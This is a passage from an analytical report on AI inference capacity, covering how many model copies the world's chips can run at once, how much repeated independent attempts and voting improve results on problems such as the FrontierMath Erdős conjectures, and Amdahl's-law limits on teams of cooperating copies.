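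R is much harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, so an eight-hour day of thinking comes to about 240,000 tokens. This assumes that a token of human thought is equal to a token from GPT-5. Epoch AI's alternative estimate uses METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically needs between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

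| How one working day converts to tokens | Tokens per day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| METR tasks, low end | 800,000 | about 24 million |
| METR tasks, high end | 8 million | about 2.4 million |

The highest count is 33 times the lowest, even though the chips, the model and the day's output are the same in every row. Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers by combining the two methods. The METR tasks alone give a similar figure: the middle of their range (on a logarithmic scale) is about 2.5 million tokens a day, or 7.5 million workers. The thinking-speed method seems to affect the top of the confidence interval more than the median.

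Neither conversion suits every job. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but can use a great many to find a bug. The same chips could therefore do the work of tens of millions of translators but only a few million programmers.

Epoch AI also compares its result with an older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, 10^25 operations a day is enough for about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. It calls this "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate, but that estimate is 7 million, which is only 70 times larger. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million. The brain method also assumes brains that run all day, while Epoch AI's digital workers work eight hours. Counted in eight-hour days, the brain method gives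 about 350,000 workers, so Epoch AI's estimate is only 20 times larger.

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies also assumes that each copy needs 100 trillion (10^14) operations a second, a figure based on the brain. Based on Epoch AI's guesses about its size, GPT-5 would need between 3.5 and 21 trillion operations a second to produce 35 tokens a second, a typical speed for a commercial model. That is 5 to 30 times less than Karnofsky assumed. But his copies could do any remote job, and a model that capable may need more computation than GPT-5.

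### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A digital worker is an amount of labour, whereas the number of sessions that can run at once depends on what the chips do during a session. Epoch AI examined this in May 2026 for the open model Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

Each request has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and fill the session's KV cache. In the second, called decoding, they write the answer. Either stage can be limited by how fast the chips calculate or by how fast data moves from memory (the memory bandwidth). Epoch AI assumes that a stage takes as long as the slower of calculation and data movement.

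Suppose B copies share a rack, and each has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and writes an answer of 1,000. Epoch AI's figures, in milliseconds, come to roughly this:

| | Calculation | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading all the prompts | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Writing all the answers | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds is the time spent reading the weights. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so it reads the 500 gigabytes of weights in 0.87 milliseconds, and it has to do this for each of the 1,000 tokens, however many copies share the batch. The other large data term, 0.5 × B, is the time spent reading every copy's cache.

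Reading prompts mostly keeps the arithmetic units busy, while writing answers mostly keeps the memory busy. Serving software therefore processes the next batch's prompts while the current batch waits for memory, a method called chunked prefill. The full cycle for B copies then takes 1.5 × B milliseconds or 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds, whichever is longer. The two times are equal at about 870 copies.

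Below that number, extra copies are nearly free. Above it, the arithmetic units have no spare time, and the rack's throughput (the tokens it produces each second for all its copies together) stops growing. The formula gives these idealised speeds:

| Copies on one rack | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 767 |
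| 1,740 | 667,000 | 383 |

Running 870 copies instead of one multiplies the rack's output by 580 and slows each copy by only a third. The rack can run more than 870, but doubling that number adds no output and halves each copy's speed.

The threshold is approximate. Epoch AI gives the calculation time for writing as 0.3 × B in one place and 0.5 × B in another, and the smaller value would put the threshold closer to 1,090 copies. The threshold also falls as prompts get longer, to about 130 copies at 25,000 tokens. This is because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the work of reading a prompt grows faster than its length.

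Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Epoch also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This can triple the speed of writing but doesn't help with reading. With these adjustments, the formulas give about 400,000 tokens a second for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips with prompts of 8,000 tokens. This figure is an extrapolation, because the tests used much smaller sets of chips than a full rack.

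### How many copies at once

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks. Together they hold 3.4 million chips and account for roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the racks could generate each second if they all ran Kimi K2.6. Dividing that total by 35 tokens a second, which Epoch assumes is about the slowest speed users will accept, gives the number of copies.

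| Length of prompt | Tokens per second, all racks | Copies at once | Copies per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million | about 11,900 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million | about 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 14 million | about 300 |

These numbers assume that every rack serves this one model, with none used for training, and that every copy is always reading a prompt or writing an answer. People pause to read and agents wait for tools, so far more sessions can be open than are active at any moment. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. If so, the same chips could run fewer copies of it.

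Karnofsky's 300 million falls inside this range, though his figure was for a single developer's chips in about 2036, while the table covers most of Nvidia's recent output, spread among many owners. The world could already run hundreds of millions of copies of a model about as capable as GPT-5, at least for short requests. His scenario also requires a model that can do any remote job, which does not exist yet.

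One copy's daily output is roughly comparable to a human worker's. At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. If it needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, that is enough to do what a person does in 0.4 to 3.8 working days.

As prompts get longer, the number of copies falls much faster than the prompt length grows. Between the first and last rows of the table, the prompt becomes 16 times longer and the number of copies falls by a factor of 40. Long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower rows are therefore a better guide than the first to what the chips can do for agents.

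The last row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treats each request as new, so the chips have to process all 128,000 tokens before they generate 1,000. An agent usually adds a little to a context that the chips have already processed. In the benchmark that Quilici and colleagues built to imitate this work, the system finds more than 95% of the context in its cache and doesn't have to process it again.

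Memory then becomes the main limit. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips have to read it for every token they write. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, a rack could read about 38,000 such caches a second, enough for about 1,100 copies at 35 tokens a second each. This rough calculation leaves out the time to fetch the weights and the gains from speculative decoding. It suggests a rack might run a few times as many long agent sessions as the table shows, but still far fewer than the number of short conversations it could run.

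Nvidia describes a newer benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, that directly counts how many agents a system can run while meeting set limits on response time and writing speed. The test replays recorded coding sessions, with requests that average about 27,000 tokens and simulated waits for tools. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, or about 4,100 for a rack of 72. Epoch AI's model implies about 3,600 copies per rack at a similar prompt length. The close match is partly luck, because the benchmark runs a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and includes agents that are waiting for a tool, but it still makes a tenfold error less likely.

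### Fewer copies that run faster

A company can put fewer copies on a rack to make each one faster, but the rack then produces less in total and every token costs more. Erdil (2025) models this choice in *Inference Economics of Language Models* by searching over batch sizes and ways of splitting a model between chips to find the fastest one copy can write at a given cost per token. His calculation includes the time chips spend sending results to one another, which becomes a serious obstacle when a company spreads one copy's work over many chips.

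Measurements show how steep the price is. SemiAnalysis' *GPU comparison* sets GB300 racks against the older H200 chips at three levels of speed per user:

| Speed per user | GB300: sessions at once | GB300: cost per million tokens | H200: sessions at once | H200: cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | about 1,402 | $0.12 | about 390 | $0.75 |
| Middle | about 578 | $0.29 | about 67 | $2.88 |
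| Fastest | about 134 | $1.19 | about 14 | $9.94 |

On the GB300, going from the slowest level to the fastest cuts the number of sessions to about a tenth and makes each token ten times as expensive. The cost estimates cover running the hardware, and the price a developer charges customers also includes its profit.

Newer chips have a larger advantage when users want more speed, so how many more copies they can run depends on the speed required. A GB300 produces about 12 times as many tokens as an H200 at the slowest speed and about 17 times as many at the fastest. Mujtaba reports that in AA-AgentPerf, which strictly limits response time, an H200 could run only 1.4 agents, while a GB300 could run about 40 times as many.

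Dedicating a whole rack to one copy speeds it up only to a point. With Epoch AI's fitted values for Kimi K2.6, each token would take nearly 3 milliseconds for fetching the weights and another 5 for other delays, so the copy would generate about 125 tokens a second. Speculative decoding might triple that speed. The single copy would run perhaps ten times faster than an ordinary one, but the same rack could have run thousands of ordinary copies.

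Whether a copy is faster than a person again depends on how human work is converted into tokens. Human thinking at 380 words a minute is about 8 tokens a second, so a copy that writes 35 tokens a second is about four times faster. But if GPT-5 needs between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, the copy would take between 48 minutes and eight hours, which is at best slightly faster than the person.

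The copies in *AI 2027* that work at 30 times human speed look demanding by comparison. To match them, a model that used as many tokens as GPT-5 would have to write between 830 and 8,300 tokens a second. Amodei based his estimate of speed on single pages, but a reasoning model may write many pages of working for each page it delivers. A future model could reach 30 times human speed by using fewer tokens for the same work.

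Different chips could also help. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, OpenAI and other leading developers are evaluating systems from Cerebras and Nvidia's Groq line that favour very fast replies to each user over total output. The most obvious use is live conversation, where people notice delays. A developer might also pay for speed on a long chain of reasoning, because extra copies can't start a step that depends on an earlier one until that one is finished.

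### Supply and demand

The number of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Demand still exceeded supply, and the main bottleneck was probably high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds the weights and the caches, most of which is made by three companies.

Total computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's data, while OpenAI's has grown around fourfold a year. If OpenAI kept up that pace and used the same share of its computing power for running models, the 7 million digital workers of October 2025 would have become about 28 million a year later. This assumes that a newer model needs as much computation as GPT-5 for a day's work, but OpenAI's best models may need more.

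Computing power is an imperfect measure of how many agents the chips can run, because long sessions depend heavily on memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of context already cached and adds about 1,000 new ones.

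By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak computing power grew only 2.6 times. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300. They supplied 73% of agent capacity but half of peak computing power. If agent capacity kept growing at this rate, new chips alone would take about three years to offset the hundredfold increase in inference per task that Ord considered.

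Epoch AI had found slower growth in its May model, about 3.4 times a year for both short and long requests. That model assumes that the chips process every prompt from the beginning, which makes calculation more important. The November index assumes that they have already processed nearly all of each prompt, so its figure fits agents better, but it describes what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the prediction.

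The 4.6-fold growth probably won't last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If that rate holds, growth in the total will slow towards 3.3-fold a year. The change from the H200 to the GB300 also brought an unusually large gain, eightfold per chip on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI expects a gain of about 2.2 times from the next generation, Vera Rubin.

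Demand seems to be growing even faster. In May, Epoch AI reported that Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second and all providers together about 5 billion, and that both totals had been growing roughly tenfold a year. These totals probably include tokens that models read as well as tokens they write. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, Google would need to generate only about 130 million tokens a second, well within what the world's chips could supply for short requests.

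These figures also count tokens served, and companies can't serve more tokens than their chips produce. If usage grew tenfold while the hardware's capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4 times, the rest must have come from using idle chips, smaller models, more efficient software or a larger share of cached text, which takes less compute. Tenfold growth in tokens therefore doesn't mean that demand for large models grew tenfold.

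Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens would be needed if other programmers used AI as heavily as those at the largest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those two rates, the roughly 14 million programmers who use AI every day would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The racks sold by the end of 2025 could supply 6 billion tokens a second with prompts of 25,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000.

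With the shorter of those prompts, when demand overtakes supply depends heavily on initial demand. Suppose supply starts at 6 billion tokens a second and grows 3.4 times a year, while demand grows tenfold a year. Demand passes supply in less than five months if it starts at 4 billion tokens a second, and in a little over three years if it starts at 200 million. If supply grows 4.6 times a year instead, these times lengthen to about six months and nearly four and a half years.

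Use inside AI companies can grow much faster than either. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about once a month. Chip supply could not keep up with that for long, because doubling every month means a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

If demand outpaces supply, Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from large models to rise. Companies would keep those models for the work that pays best, such as programming, and move everyday users to smaller ones. Anthropic has already responded to heavy demand by reducing customers' usage limits at peak hours and offering incentives for off-peak use.

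## Whether many independent attempts solve harder problems

A developer whose chips can run thousands of copies could give them all the same problem and let each work alone. Because their outputs vary, one may find an answer that most of them miss. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

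If a model proves a certain theorem in 2% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will include at least one proof about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100).

Repeated attempts work only if p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is large enough for a success to come in a feasible number of attempts. A model's p is rarely exactly zero, because it gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including the right proof. But a success takes about 1/p attempts on average, so a chance of one in a trillion is effectively zero.

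Someone also has to recognise the right answer, since the 100 attempts will produce about two proofs and 98 failures.

### Voting when nobody can check

Without a verifier, the copies can vote. The case for voting goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: the voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

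When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. If 30% of copies solve a maths problem and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer wins. A right answer that only 2% of copies find will normally lose. Voting therefore makes a model more reliable on questions where its most common answer is already right, while a verifier can pick out a right answer that the model rarely finds.

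### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help models solve problems. They used two sets of maths word problems, a set of theorems to prove in Lean (a language in which a program can check every step of a proof), a set of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The models made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, or 250 at each software bug. Every attempt at a problem started from the same prompt, without access to the other attempts. Brown and colleagues then calculated the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, which they call coverage.

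| Model and problems | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, maths problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All Pythia models, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

Many attempts with a weaker model fixed more of the software bugs than one attempt with the best system of the time, which fixed 43%. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

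In the last row, p is effectively zero, and Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia had seen too little code in training. The 57% in the row above probably overstates Pythia-160M's ability, because a maths problem counts as solved if the final answer is right, and 10,000 tries give the model many chances to guess it. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers to grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, but those answers came from Llama 3 8B, a far stronger model.

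Recognising the right answer was much harder on the maths problems, where no program could check the work. For Llama 3 8B, coverage on the harder set (the share of problems with at least one right answer) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same increase in attempts, even the method that improved most went only from picking the right answer on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

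### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Software tests can check a program automatically, but a wrong program sometimes passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how such errors affect repeated attempts. They had models write short programs, used each task's ordinary tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed.

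Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. If a weak model keeps trying until a program passes, its accuracy can't exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a strong model does better than that in a single attempt, the weak one can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program does harm. It was often below ten, even with free computation, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and passing programs for hard problems are more likely to be wrong.

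Hard problems need better verifiers. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being right, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the copies keep trying until the verifier accepts an answer, that answer is right with probability p / (p + 0.01 × (1 − p)), which falls as p falls.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 99% |
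| 2% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so extra copies can't improve these figures. If a developer set Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies to work on a problem that only one in ten million could solve, the verifier would have to wrongly accept far fewer than one answer in ten million. A proof checker can meet that standard, but most software tests can't, nor can a person judging many plausible essays.

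Stroebl and colleagues used 2024 models and simple tasks, and better tests would raise the ceiling. But their argument applies to any model as long as the verifier makes some mistakes of this kind.

### What newer models gain

Today's models still benefit from a few extra tries. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 29 tasks that involve games. Astra solved 11 tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. If every attempt at every task had the first round's 38% chance of success, three attempts would have solved about 76% of the tasks, but Astra solved 62%. It solved ten of the 18 on all three attempts, so most of the solved tasks had not needed the extra attempts.

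Newer training methods may make large numbers of attempts less useful. Several recent analyses, described in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), found that training a model to reason raises its success rate on a single attempt but often lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Training data usually contain only one or a few worked solutions to each problem, so the model learns to favour similar reasoning and may neglect unusual approaches that would occasionally have worked. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports results at up to 256 attempts and recommends looking at the whole curve of success against number of attempts, because a model can improve on the first attempt even as it becomes able to solve fewer problems within 256.

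Independent attempts also have an advantage over a single long one because each starts afresh. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared independent attempts with agents that revise their work in a loop. On competitive programming problems, the independent attempts solved more for the same money or the same number of calls to the model. Some of the agents that failed had cycled through similar wrong strategies. The gains can still run out on harder problems. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) found that brute-force sampling levelled off on scientific discovery problems, with many cases unsolved even on large budgets.

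### Why copies of one model fail together

For a single problem and a fixed prompt, the formula for repeated attempts is exact, because each copy samples independently from the same probabilities. Across a set of problems, however, the copies' failures are correlated, because they have the same weights and therefore the same gaps in ability. One copy's failure is evidence that the problem is hard for this model and that the other copies will fail too.

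The formula therefore goes wrong when p is an average success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of all its attempts at 100 theorems. If it has a 2% chance on each theorem, it will prove about 87 of them with 100 attempts at each. If instead it has a 20% chance on ten theorems and no chance on the other 90, its average is still 2%, but it will prove only ten. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that coverage falls short of the formula whenever problems differ in difficulty, and that it can never exceed the share of problems on which p is above zero.

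Differences in difficulty also explain the slow, steady gains that Brown and colleagues found. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that a set of maths problems can contain many with very low success rates per attempt, and the model keeps solving these one by one long after it has solved the easy ones.

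Majority voting has the same weakness. A model that is right 60% of the time may be right every time on 60% of the questions and wrong every time on the rest. A majority vote of 101 copies would then score 60%, rather than the 98% expected if their errors were independent. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used language models to represent voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and errors for the worst-served group were no lower with five runs than with one. Llama varied more, but gave the same vote every time for 84% to 90% of voters.

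Most cases lie somewhere in between. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. However large the group, it is never equivalent to more than 1/γ independent voters. If γ is 0.1, 101 voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones. If each of those nine is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time. This figure is a rough guide, because the formula compares how much the vote share varies rather than how often the majority is right.

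Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. The study did not test copies of a single model, but their errors should be even more correlated, since copies share everything that made those models alike.

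In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. If each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer about as often, so this figure would be little evidence of knowledge that the vote missed.

### How similar are the copies' ideas?

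Copies can also waste attempts by repeating the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity score above 0.8, whereas unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated texts are too easy a comparison, because answers to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original data scored that high two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues had no human answers to compare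 with, and conclude that the evidence doesn't settle how uniform the models are.

Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, about 80% compared it to a river, but the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Choosing by vote would always select the river. A search with a good verifier could select the calligrapher, although it would take more attempts to find than the river.

A developer can make the copies more varied by changing what each one reads. Schaeffer and colleagues increased the variety of answers through prompting alone. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gave one model three different sets of examples or context for identifying speakers at council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were unique to it, and a vote among the three was right 87.7% of the time, a modest improvement over the best single version.

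### FrontierMath Erdős

Erdős problems are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at these problems, with success rates of 1% to 2% and most successes on the easier ones. Because this average combines easy and hard problems, it is weak evidence of whether more attempts would solve the hard ones.

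*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduced a more controlled test in September 2026. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August and important enough for a solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and a separate program checks the result. This almost rules out wrong proofs, so the test measures whether the model can find a correct one.

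Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra's attempts cost roughly $20,000 in total, or about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports further attempts by Astra with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved.

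| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, its two successes in the official run, every time it tried, so repetition added nothing there. Repetition seems more likely to have helped with problems 548 and 571, each of which Astra solved in only one of three attempts. But every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so larger budgets may explain as much of the gain as repetition does. One of these solutions, to problem 1, came from the official run, where Epoch AI had metered Astra at roughly half its true prices. This let the attempt run to $405, and Epoch AI did not count the result after correcting the prices.

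The 172 failures don't show whether more attempts would solve any of the 56 problems. Each problem received only about three attempts, and a problem with a 2% success rate per attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts 94% of the time. If all 56 had the same success rate, 172 failures would put it below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. 100 attempts at each problem would solve about four in five of them if the rate were just under that limit, and none if it were zero. Running that test would cost Epoch AI about $1.7 million, at $300 an attempt. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding more problems can't replace those attempts, because the results of three attempts per problem don't determine the results of a hundred unless one assumes something about how difficulty varies.

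Some of the attempts seem to have explored different routes. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem to be essentially the same. An attempt could also involve more than one copy, because the agent could delegate tasks to subagents.

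The success rates probably understate mathematical ability because proofs must be written in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Copies may find some correct arguments that they can't formalise within their budget. Accepting ordinary proofs would raise p, but mathematicians would have to check them by hand.

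A better model soon achieved more than the extra attempts had. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. OpenAI said that an unreleased model produced 372 results, almost all from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A single agent can still use a lot of computation, so these results don't cleanly separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more attempts.

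### Where extra attempts pay off

Repeated attempts can widen the set of problems a model solves without changing its weights, so they can move GATE's extensive margin. How far they move it depends on how much a solution is worth, because a success costs c / p on average, where c is the price of one attempt and p is its chance of success. At $300 an attempt and a 2% success rate, a solution costs $15,000 on average, which is a low price for resolving a famous conjecture but far too much for fixing a routine bug. At a success rate of one in a million, the average cost is $300 million.

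The best candidates are problems whose solutions are easy to check rigorously, such as formal proofs, programs with thorough tests, and the search for security holes, where an attack either works or doesn't. Legal advice and business strategy are poor candidates because nobody can easily check a thousand proposals, and a vote returns whatever the model would usually have said. Experimental science is in between, because an experiment can be an excellent check but takes time and money.

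Long projects are also difficult because every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will probably complete a 100-step job at least once in 500 attempts. For a 1,000-step job, each attempt has a chance of about 5 in 10^23, so no plausible number of copies would help. If a verifier can check each step, however, three tries per step give an 88% chance of finishing the 1,000-step job. Checking each step helps far more in this case than repeating the whole job, but the attempts are then no longer independent, because each copy has to build on steps that other copies have completed.

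## Whether copies that work together outperform one

When copies build on each other's work, some of them have to wait. For example, a copy that tests a program can't start until another copy has written it. This waiting limits how much faster a team can be than a single copy, even if the copies never make mistakes or misunderstand each other.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit in the 1960s for computers with several processors. Suppose a job takes one worker ten hours. Nine hours of the work can be divided evenly among any number of workers, but the remaining hour consists of steps that must be done one after another. Ten workers finish the divisible work in 54 minutes and still need the other hour. The job takes them 1.9 hours, so they are about 5.3 times as fast as one worker. A million workers would also need that hour, so no team can be more than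 ten times as fast as one worker.

If p is the share of the work that divides and s is the number of workers, the speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of work that divides | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The exponent k is defined so that N copies achieve as much as N^k copies that combine perfectly. Under Amdahl's law, k falls as the team grows. On a job that is 90% divisible, ten copies do the work of 5.3, which makes k about 0.72. A thousand copies do the work of 9.9, which makes k about 0.33. For Karnofsky's 300 million copies, k would be about 0.12.

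A developer can raise the limit by speeding up the steps that can't be divided among copies. If it gives those steps to a copy that has a rack of chips to itself and runs ten times faster, the sequential hour shrinks to six minutes and the limit rises from 10 to 100. The developer can also raise the limit by giving the team a bigger job. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job size, but a company with more copies may choose to translate more documents, and the sequential part may hardly grow.

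The law also assumes that one worker could finish the job alone, so it can't show whether a team can do something that no single copy could.

### Teams of up to five copies

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five copies of a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams worked on three programming projects: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data and a program that draws an image. Each project had 20 subtasks, each with its own test.

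The researchers wrote three versions of every project. The parallel version had 18 independent subtasks, the mixed version had ten subtasks in a chain and ten independent ones, and the serial version had 16 that depended on one another. They treated 90%, 50% and 20% of the work in these versions as divisible among copies, so by Amdahl's law a team of five could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one copy.

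In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. The speed-ups followed the predicted order, with the largest on parallel projects and almost none on serial ones. On the parallel projects, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of Amdahl's limit, but the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6's speed-up and the limit wasn't statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the copies had to divide the work themselves. The median speed-up over all runs was 1.36 with assigned work and 0.88 without, so a typical self-organised team was slower than one copy. Its members edited the same file at the same time, replaced files a teammate had finished, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests during a run rose from 4 to 19. Copies also spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing anything.

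Self-organised teams had one advantage. When a copy was slow, the others could take over unfinished work, so the median wait for the slowest member was only 1.4 seconds per round, compared with 2.6. This saving was far too small to make up for the conflicts.

Teams also used more tokens. On serial projects with assigned work, they used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single copy, on average, to finish 1.13 times as fast. A company might pay for that many extra tokens in an emergency, but it is unlikely to do so for routine work.

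In both experiments, the researchers told the copies which subtasks depended on which. On a real project, someone has to work out these dependencies, often after the work has begun, so assigning work well would be harder.

### One budget, one agent or several

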